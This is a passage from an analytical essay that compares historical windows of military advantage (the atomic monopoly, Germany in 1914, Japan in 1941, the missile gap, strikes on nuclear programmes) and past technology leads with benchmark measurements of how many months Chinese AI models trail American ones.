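Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that Truman hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, particularly over Eastern Europe. If Truman did hope for this, he was disappointed. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks the American monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, since he did not want to look intimidated. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows what Stalin would have done if the United States had not had the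 bomb. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither theory nor history has fully explained American leaders' choices about nuclear weapons.

The timing is probably the most useful part of this record for AI. The United States took longer to build a usable force than the Soviet Union took to build a bomb, so the American monopoly ended before the arsenal was large. A country with an AI lead of some months would face the same problem if it needed years to adapt its armed forces. Its government could also overestimate how long the lead would last, as American analysts did before 1949. On the other hand, everyone had seen what one atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, and there has been no comparable demonstration of what a better AI model does to a rival state. Truman's government also owned its bombs and faced a rival that could not retaliate in kind, whereas China can.

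### Germany in 1914

German generals had wanted an early war for some time. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told Kaiser Wilhelm II that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. Admiral Tirpitz asked for another eighteen months to prepare the navy, and Germany did not go to war. By 1914 the generals were worried about a Russian programme that would add several hundred thousand men to Russia's peacetime army by 1917. Russia was also using French loans to build railways that would bring its troops to the border faster. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia finished mobilising, so the railways threatened that plan. In the spring of 1914 Moltke told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany should fight while it still had a chance of winning. Jagow later recalled refusing to provoke a war.

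In July 1914, after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne, Germany promised to support Austria against Serbia even if Russia intervened. Fritz Fischer, in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961), argued that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and accepted or sought war to do so. Konrad Jarausch and others instead describe a calculated risk. In their account, which is close to Fearon's, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought that if Russia did not back down, war in 1914 was better than war in 1917. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), holds several governments responsible.

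Like the Russian programme, a very large data centre has a planned completion date that a rival can learn years ahead. Military planners who depend on a weakness in a rival's computer networks may feel the same pressure as Moltke once they learn when the rival will fix it. But the German generals expected to win by taking ground with an army whose uses they thought they understood. RAND blames exaggerated faith in the offensive for much of the dangerous behaviour of 1914. Such faith would be harder to sustain against a nuclear-armed opponent, unless a government came to believe that its AI could disarm that opponent.

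### Japan in 1941

Japan was growing weaker relative to the United States in two ways. In July 1940 Congress voted to expand the American navy by about 70 per cent. Japan's fleet was about 70 per cent as strong as the American fleet in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected it to be about half as strong in 1943 and less than a third as strong in 1944. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. The freeze soon stopped sales of American oil, which supplied roughly four fifths of what Japan used. The Japanese navy had enough oil in storage for about two years, or less if it had to fight.

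Japan could restore its oil imports by giving up much of what it had conquered in China, or it could seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Its leaders chose to seize the oil fields, and they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering. They hoped to fortify the western Pacific so heavily that the Americans would settle rather than accept the losses needed to retake it.

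Scott Sagan, in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), treats this as a gamble that made some sense to leaders who thought the alternative was certain decline. Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* (2013) puts more weight on the workings of a government in which many members doubted that Japan could win but none would take responsibility for stopping the war. Historians also disagree about the embargo. Jonathan Utley, in *Going to War with Japan* (1985), argues that officials administering the freeze cut off all oil, which Roosevelt had not intended. If he is right, the United States greatly shortened Japan's temporary advantage without quite deciding to.

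Controls on chip exports resemble the oil embargo on Japan, and they too could accidentally shorten the time a rival has to act. But Japan's admirals could calculate when their ships would run out of oil. A country that can no longer buy advanced chips can keep using the ones it has for years and falls behind gradually, so it faces no such deadline. The scale also differs, since Japan's leaders believed the embargo would soon disable their whole fleet and economy.

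### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 long-range missiles in the early 1960s, far more than the United States planned to have by then. Many Americans concluded that for a few years the Soviet Union might be able to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting about his missile factories, and in November 1958 he demanded that Western troops leave Berlin. John F. Kennedy made the predicted missile gap an issue in his 1960 campaign.

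Satellite photographs showed that the Soviet missile lead Americans had feared did not exist. In September 1961 American intelligence reduced its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the real number was lower still. The United States was well ahead. During the Berlin crisis that year, White House advisers studied a limited first strike on the Soviet Union's small force, but Kennedy did not order one.

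Historians disagree about how far the overestimate of Soviet missiles was an honest mistake. Analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build because they could not see how many had been built, and a few U-2 spy flights could not prove that no missiles were hidden. Christopher Preble, in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004), stresses domestic politics and the wish to spend more on defence. Fear of a missile gap did not lead to war, but it led the United States to speed up its missile programmes, including those for the missiles it placed in Turkey and Italy.

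Analysts could misread an AI gap in the same way if they inferred the quality of a rival's secret models from the number of chips it owned. Companies seeking investment or government contracts also have reasons to exaggerate, as Khrushchev did. Photographs disproved the missile gap, but they could not settle a dispute about AI models. Tests of released models do give outsiders some information that the analysts of 1958 lacked.

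### How often states act

In *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow was sceptical that states usually act on temporary advantages. Germany's history supports his view. Germany had a better opportunity for war in 1905 than in 1914, because Russia had just lost a war with Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Some German officials saw this, but the government kept the peace.

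The best systematic evidence concerns attacks on nuclear programmes, where a state can try to stop a rival before it obtains the bomb. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey from about 2012, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many of these were repeated attacks by the same country, often in a war that had started for other reasons. Sorted by attacker and target, his survey contains six pairs in which one side struck:

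- the Allies against German facilities in occupied Norway
- Iran against Iraq
- Iraq against Iran
- the United States against Iraq
- Israel against Iraq
- Israel against Syria

In seven other pairs, one side seriously considered striking a country without nuclear weapons but did not do so: Egypt against Israel, India against Pakistan, Pakistan against India, the Soviet Union against South Africa, the United States against China, and both the United States and South Korea against North Korea. Only Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were surprise attacks in peacetime. The survey leaves Iran's programme, which Israel and then the United States bombed in June 2025, as an open case.

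*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) analysed attacks, and serious plans for attacks, on nuclear programs between 1941 and 2000. It found that states were more likely to act against a country they had already fought, a highly autocratic one, or one whose foreign policy interests differed from theirs. It found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. A later reanalysis, recorded by FORRT, used the original data and code and obtained the same estimate for past conflict. This rules out a calculation error but doesn't test the theory on new cases.

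The finding about retaliation seems at odds with some individual cases. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States spared Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it feared the military consequences, and that India worried about condemnation when it left Pakistan's enrichment plant alone. The finding and these accounts can both hold if such concerns affect particular decisions but do not predict, across all cases, which programmes are attacked.

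The Chinese case also shows how a motive for preventive action can weaken. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. That December the Joint Chiefs reported that a conventional attack was feasible, but recommended considering nuclear weapons. According to RAND, a study by several departments had already concluded that a Chinese bomb would not be a substantial military threat. China tested one in October 1964. American officials had known they were running out of time to stop it, but many of them decided that this did not matter very much. An American government might similarly accept a Chinese AI system as good as its own if it thought the military balance would stay about the same.

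Attacks on nuclear programmes do not always delay them for long. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that they can push a programme into secrecy and give outsiders a false sense of security. Attacks succeed more easily when a programme depends on a single facility, as in Iraq and Syria, than when it has several, as in Iran. AI is probably closer to the Iranian case, because a developer can spread its computing over many sites and keep copies of its models elsewhere. At least four countries have also captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes, according to Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*.

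All of these counts suffer from *selection bias*, which arises when the cases people study differ systematically from the ones they leave out. People write far more about 1914 than about years in which a worried government did nothing. Suppose that historians examine ten great wars and find that one side feared decline in six of them. If there were 200 periods in which some state feared decline, only 3 per cent of them ended in such a war, so the six wars would support the theory much less strongly than they seem to.

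Fuhrmann and Kreps reduced this problem by including attacks that governments considered and rejected, as they explain on the political science site Good Authority. But they could include only plans that became known, and secret discussions are more likely to become known in countries that open their archives. Their data also provide little information about countries that never started a programme because they expected an attack. If deterrence works as Debs and Monteiro describe, there may be many such countries, and a list of attacks would then understate what the threat of attack achieved.

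## How long earlier military technology leads lasted

The argument for acting early assumes that a lead will soon fade. Earlier leads in military technology did fade, but one lasted four months and another 34 years. In the table, a rival counts as having caught up once it has done what the first column describes. The last column is based on a different test.

| What counts as catching up | First state | First rival | Lead | Lead by another test |
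|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | Satellites that returned photographs: the United States led by 20 months (August 1960 to April 1962) |
| Using chlorine gas in battle | Germany, April 1915 | Britain, September 1915 | 5 months | Masks for all British troops in France: under 3 months |
| Having an all-big-gun battleship in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months | A German one with turbine engines: 5 years 8 months |
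| Testing a two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | Dropping one from an aircraft: the Soviet Union led by 6 months |
| Testing an atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | Dropping one from an aircraft: 6 years 2 months |
| Having missiles with several separately aimed warheads in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years | The same on submarines: 6 to 7 years |
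| Having a stealth aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years | Counting from the more advanced American F-22: 12 years |

Which country was ahead on the hydrogen bomb depends on which test is counted. The United States tested a two-stage bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a separate fusion stage, in 1952, but the device weighed more than 70 tonnes, far too much for a bomber. The Soviet Union was the first to drop a two-stage bomb from an aircraft. The United States did not do so until May 1956, although it had bombs that its aircraft could carry from 1954. In August 1953, the Soviet Union had also tested a single-stage bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. If that bomb counts, the American lead was only nine months.

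A lead in the number of weapons can outlast a lead in technology. Germany had its first all-big-gun battleship within three years of Britain, but at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 it had 16 of them and Britain had 28. A country may also learn to defend itself against a weapon before it can make one, as Britain did with gas. In 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft, though Serbia has never built one. A state in a window of vulnerability may gain more from a defence against a weapon than from its own copy of it.

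These seven cases do not show how often leads close, because they include only technologies that a rival eventually matched.

### Late starts and slow work

A rival can be behind because it started late or because it works more slowly. The length of a lead is

lead = rival's delay in starting + time the rival takes − time the leader took.

Britain began building HMS *Dreadnought*, the first all-big-gun battleship, in October 1905 and finished it in 14 months. Germany began the *Nassau* nearly 22 months later and took 26 months, so Britain's lead was about 34 months (22 + 26 − 14). The United States started its full-scale atomic bomb programme in 1942 and took about three years. The Soviet Union had only a small programme until August 1945, about three years after the American start, and then took four years, so the American lead was about four years (3 + 4 − 3).

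The Soviet lead in satellites lasted only four months because the United States had begun work on its own before Sputnik's launch. Both countries had announced years earlier that they would launch satellites, and the American army already had a suitable rocket.

Stealth fighters are at the other extreme. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reports that the F-22 became operational in 2005, about twenty years after the project started. China started work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017, so it also took about twenty years. The 12-year gap in the table therefore comes almost entirely from China's late start. China saved almost no time even though it had stolen American designs, which should have let it see what works and skip the failures.

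### Money, organisation and know-how

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on whether other countries can afford the technology and change how their armed forces recruit, train and operate. High costs favour rich states, but a need for major reorganisation can handicap them, because large, established forces may resist change. The inventor's lead should be brief when an innovation is cheap and needs little reorganisation, since it should spread fast, and longest when it is expensive and also needs major reorganisation.

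The lead in chlorine gas was short because chemical factories already made chlorine, and soldiers could release it from cylinders when the wind was right. The lead in aircraft carriers has lasted much longer. According to Al Jundi's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Soviet navy had the money and expertise for carriers but could not match the American ones. A carrier is useful only if pilots, deck crews, mechanics and escort ships can work together, which takes years of practice. If catching up means having one carrier at sea, a rival might do so decades before it could use carriers as well as the United States does.

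The organisational half of the theory is difficult to test, because nobody can directly observe an organisation's ability to change. In his chapter on suicide bombing, Horowitz measured terrorist groups' flexibility by their age. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, argued that size would be a better measure.

Stealth fighters fit the theory less well. They are expensive, but China could afford them, and they require less reorganisation of an air force than carriers do of a navy. Horowitz wrote that copying specific technologies is not difficult. Gilli and Gilli quote this as an example of the mistake they want to correct, and argue that making modern weapons has itself become the main obstacle.

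Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are hard to copy because they are so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each new part can interfere with many others. On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make it visible to radar. A country needs laboratories, precise tools and experienced workers, which economists call *absorptive capacity*, before it can make much use of foreign designs. It also needs *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. The United States once lost some of this knowledge. When it tried to remake a material for its nuclear warheads that it had last produced in the 1980s, few records remained and almost all the experts had left. Gilli and Gilli report that it took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

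Gilli and Gilli's two main cases are the *Dreadnought* and the F-22. German shipyards were still drawing obsolete designs in late 1905, though they had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903, and the head of the navy had obstructed research on turbines. Yet by 1910–11 German companies were making modern turbines without foreign partners. Germany's 6-inch armour was about as effective as British 8-inch armour. At Jutland, 2.3 per cent of German shots hit, against 2.45 per cent of British ones. Gilli and Gilli estimate that catching up took three to five years. Germany caught up largely by using the skills of its civilian steel and chemical industries.

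China had far more help. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it obtained the F-117 that had come down in Serbia. But it could not make the reliable engine it needed, despite spending about $22 billion on the problem between 2010 and 2015. One estimate put each J-20 at $100 million to $120 million, compared with about $143 million for an F-22, so copying had saved some money. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli still considered the J-20 inferior.

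Since that judgement was made, China has put Chinese engines in its production J-20s and, by most outside counts, has built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s. This suggests that the difficulties delayed China without stopping it, though it does not settle how well the two aircraft compare. The comparison with Germany is also imperfect, because Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial countries and already built battleships, whereas China in the 1990s had experience mainly with Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference may therefore come from China's lower starting point rather than the complexity of modern weapons.

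### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

Some technologies matter more for their use across the economy than as weapons. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding studies *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most industries. He argues that a country rises by spreading such a technology through its economy faster than others do, and that inventing it first matters much less. According to The New Yorker's summary of his evidence, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries often credited with making the United States the world's leading economy.

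A few brilliant scientists can invent a technology, but it spreads through training, because thousands of ordinary firms can use it only if they can hire engineers who understand it. Mechanics' institutes provided this training through evening lectures during Britain's industrial revolution, and universities provided it through computer science degrees in the computer age. Germany had the star chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across more industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through the American economy, and Japan did not overtake the United States.

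In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a set of reviews by Drezner, Wei and colleagues, the political scientist David Kang offers a simpler explanation of why Japan did not catch up with the United States. Japan had far fewer people, so it could have matched the American economy only by being much more productive per person. Kang also blames Japan's unwillingness to reform for its average growth of just under 1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding replies that Japan came close enough to be a real challenger. Its economy reached 71 per cent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65 per cent for China's today. This answers the point about population but does not show that the slow spread of computers, rather than the lack of reform, held Japan back.

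Ding thinks that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because it can train and distribute more of the necessary engineers. He criticises American officials for concentrating on keeping inventions from leaking to China. If he is right, a lead of a few months in AI models will have little effect on which economy is stronger. General-purpose technologies have usually taken decades to raise productivity. Daniel Drezner, another of the reviewers, complains that this long delay leaves politicians with little they can act on. Such a slow shift also gives neither country an obvious moment when it must attack. But Ding's theory concerns economic strength over decades, and it does not rule out a state gaining a sudden advantage from one AI capability, such as breaking into its rival's military networks.

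### Which of these cases AI resembles

A trained AI model is a computer file, and a copy works as well as the original. A state that obtains its rival's model can therefore skip most of the work that delayed China's fighter, if it has enough computers to run the model. Even a rival that doesn't copy the model may not be far behind. As with the first satellites, there is little delay in starting, because companies in both the United States and China already train frontier models.

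But software does not always spread quickly. The F-35 has 5.6 million lines of code, and Gilli and Gilli consider software for sensors and flight one of the hardest parts of a modern fighter to reproduce. That code works only with a particular aircraft's radar, engines and shape, while a language model runs on the kinds of chips that many companies use. A state that obtains a language model's file also does not learn from it how to build the next model. The people who trained the model may have tacit knowledge, though they can take it with them when they change employers.

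Chips look much more like jet engines, because stolen designs are not enough to make either. Making the most advanced chips requires lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and a great deal of experience in adjusting the production process. Soviet spies learned how the United States made quiet propellers for its submarines, but Soviet machine tools could not cut metal precisely enough to produce them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought better tools from Japan's Toshiba Machine, with controls from Norway's Kongsberg, in breach of Western export rules. A lead that depends on precision equipment can therefore last many years, but a single willing supplier can shorten it.

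The length of a lead in military AI is harder to predict. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to a specific weapon. Horowitz thought that private companies might spread AI's military uses so quickly that the first mover would gain little, but he also allowed that these uses might spread slowly and give the first mover a large advantage. Gilli and Gilli expected imitation to become even harder as weapons became more autonomous, because armed forces would have to fit AI into complex machines by trial and error.

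Their prediction is more plausible for weapons than for the models themselves. A company can sell a chatbot that makes occasional mistakes, but The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. An AI system that controls such an aircraft would have to meet a similar standard, and it would still need years of testing even if language models improved.

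The leading country has to do this testing too. Suppose American companies have a suitable model seven months before Chinese companies do, and American forces then need three years to put it to military use. If Chinese forces need four years, the United States has a working system 19 months before China (7 + 48 − 36). If they need only two, China has one five months before the United States.

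## How far Chinese AI models trail American ones

The seven-month head start in that example is close to what most measurements show. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put the lag at six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put it at six and a half. ChinaTalk relies on Epoch's work and 80,000 Hours probably does too, so the three figures are not independent. Other estimates from 2026 range from a few weeks to about eight months, and one widely reported comparison in October put the gap at 3 per cent.

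### What a point on the index is worth

Epoch combines dozens of standard tests, or *benchmarks*, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it estimates how able a model must be to score 50 per cent and how steeply scores rise with ability. It then gives each model the ability score that best predicts its results on all the benchmarks it was tested on. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

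The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This rate converts a gap in points into a gap in time:

lag in months = 12 × (gap in points) ÷ 14

A Chinese model that scores 7 points below the best American one is therefore about six months behind. This conversion assumes that progress is steady, which it has not always been. The best American score rose by almost 9 points between mid-November 2025 and late April 2026, and at that rate a 7-point gap equals only about four months. The score hardly rose at all between March 2023 and April 2024, when a 3-point gap could amount to more than a year.

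Epoch avoids this problem in its own estimates of the lag by using release dates. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds how long ago the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. By this method, the lag was always between four and 14 months.

### The lag since 2023

The table applies a similar method to Epoch's scores as of August 2026. Each Chinese model listed was the country's best when it came out. The lower figure for the lag is the time since an American model first scored higher. The upper figure is the time since the release of the strongest American record-holder that the Chinese model equalled or beat. The first two rows have no upper figure because Epoch's scores do not properly cover the American frontier before GPT-4.

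| Best Chinese model | Released | Score | Points behind the best American model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 117.0 | 9 | at least 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 3 | at least 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 10 | 3.5 to 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
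| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 7 | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 8 | 4.6 to 6.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 8 | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

DeepSeek-R1, which led many people to say that China had caught up, came closer to the American frontier than any other Chinese model in the table. It scored 3 points less than OpenAI's o1, which was then five weeks old, and 3 points more than the best American model of September 2024. The gap later widened. In December 2025 the best Chinese model still scored slightly lower than o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

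The lag shrank a great deal between the spring of 2024 and January 2025. Since then it has moved between roughly three and eight months, with no clear trend. The gap in points grew from 3 in mid-2025 to 8 in May 2026, before the Chinese company Moonshot cut it to 5 with Kimi K3. The gap widened in points without a clear trend in months because American models were improving faster in early 2026, so each point took less time to gain.

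The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It grows by a day every day until a Chinese company sets a new record, then drops suddenly. The best Chinese model was seven to eight months behind on the day before Kimi K3 came out, and four to five months behind on the day of its release. News reports tend to appear just after such a drop. A few days after the release, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. He also recalls that some experts had put the lead at three years or more in 2022, though that was a judgement, not a measurement.

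Small movements in the table may be statistical noise. Epoch's 90 per cent confidence interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a five-point range equal to about four months of progress at the usual rate.

Epoch's most recent comparison is between GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 trails by six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That is longer than Kimi K3's lag in July but within the range of the previous two years.

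### Tests by the American government

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests on Chinese models. Its method treats models as students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability A, each question has a difficulty D, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so

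chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − A)/400)).

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two that DeepSeek could not have used for training. V4 Pro scored about 800 overall, while OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 scored about 1,260. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, because on the benchmarks it had chosen to publish, V4 Pro did about as well as American models released in February and March. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not select them based on DeepSeek's results.

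CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts it six months behind. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability fell between those of two Claude models released in April and May.

Epoch's scores do not suggest that CAISI was unfair, though an American agency may have an interest in finding American models ahead. On Epoch's index, V4 Pro was at least eight and a half months behind and GLM-5.2 about seven to eight, both slightly longer lags than CAISI found. However, V4 Pro was not the best Chinese model on the index that April. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, was only five to six months behind. CAISI's figure of eight months is therefore a better estimate for V4 Pro than for China as a whole.

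### Why reports in autumn 2026 disagreed

On 5 October 2026 the research service Bloomberg Intelligence reported that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3 per cent, the smallest gap it had recorded. It had put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The October figure is based on LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4 (*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, The Straits Times). In late November, however, Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

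The nine-month figure was a projection. Tom's Hardware started from an estimate by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. It expected the lag to grow to nine months if American companies did more to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. The measured lag in the same article was six to seven months, from Epoch.

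A gap can be both 3 per cent and six to seven months because the percentage compares scores, which cannot go above 100. When both countries' models get nearly everything right, their scores must be close, however long the follower took to reach that level.

Under CAISI's formula, the two figures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the best American model gains 50 points a month on CAISI's scale, roughly the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At first it has 1,000 points and the best Chinese model has 800, so the Chinese model is four months behind. A year later they have 1,600 and 1,200, and the lag is eight months. The table gives their scores on an easier test (difficulty 800) and a harder one (difficulty 1,600).

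| | Lag | Easier test: American and Chinese scores | Gap | Harder test: American and Chinese scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4 months | 76% and 50% | 26 points | 3% and 1% | 2 points |
| A year later | 8 months | 99% and 91% | 8 points | 50% and 9% | 41 points |

The lag of Chinese AI models behind American ones has doubled. Looking only at the easier test would be misleading, because the gap on that test has shrunk by more than two thirds while the gap on the harder test has grown sharply.

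CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar contrast between tests. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on one set of advanced high school mathematics problems, 98.6 per cent to 97.1, but much lower on PortBench, 42 per cent to 61.

This explains only part of the LiveBench result, because scores in the low 80s still leave room for improvement. If all LiveBench questions were equally difficult, the gap between 81.1 and 83.4 would be less than 30 points of ability under the formula, or less than a month of American progress at the pace in the example. DeepSeek's model was therefore probably almost as good as the best American one at the kinds of tasks in LiveBench. It could still be months behind on long programming jobs and unfamiliar problems, where CAISI found V4 Pro much weaker. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

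The 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, compared models using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. These ratings work like chess ratings and have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 to all of them would make the percentage smaller without changing anything about the models. With the leader at about 1,400, a gap of 1.7 per cent is about 24 points, which means voters would prefer the American model in about 53 per cent of comparisons. This is evidence that ordinary users could barely tell the two apart, but they may not have asked the questions on which the models differed most.

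### An index that changed its tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that journalists often cite. In February 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5 scored 50 on the index and the American model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. GLM-5.3 later scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65.

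Chinese models' scores fell 13 points in the autumn because Artificial Analysis had changed its method and added benchmarks on which they did worse, including one that covers how often a model makes things up. November's 18-point gap therefore cannot be compared with the 3-point gap a few months earlier. New American models also widened the gap.

Positions on this index shift quickly even when its method stays the same. Kimi K3 ranked third in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

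The estimated lag can also depend more on the index than on the model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. The Artificial Analysis index gave more than half of its weight to short coding problems and *agentic* tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. Epoch's index also accounts for how difficult each benchmark is. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never did on Epoch's. Because the forecast depends so much on the index, it is weak evidence for or against Chinese models taking the lead.

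### Chinese models and open-weight models

Reports often treat the lag of open-weight models as if it were China's. Epoch's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch had found an average lag of three months.

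Epoch also puts the average gap at 8 points. At 14 points a year, that would be almost seven months rather than four. The figures probably differ because American models were improving unusually fast in early 2026, when they gained 8 points in less than five months.

The lag of open-weight models and the lag of Chinese models are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American models are closed. But the two lags can differ. In spring 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which customers could use only through Alibaba's servers, was briefly the best Chinese model on Epoch's index. It shortened China's lag but not the open-weight lag. A very good open-weight model from an American company would shorten the open-weight lag but not China's.

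Epoch's average lag is four months for open-weight models in early 2026 and seven months for Chinese models from 2023 to 2025. Because the periods differ, these averages do not show that China is doing worse than open-weight developers. If the best open-weight model is Chinese, China cannot be further behind than open-weight models are when both are measured by the same method on the same day. Likewise, an increase from Mozilla's three to six months to a measured six to seven months for China would not by itself show that China had fallen further behind.

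### Errors in both directions

Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so the scores overstate how well the models do other tasks. They can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cyber skills. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well below the frontier in cyber skills. It also did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

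American developers also choose which results to publish, so selective publication distorts the gap only if Chinese developers do it more. DeepSeek's estimate of a two-month lag, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight months, suggests that selective publication can hide a large part of the lag, but this comparison covers only one model.

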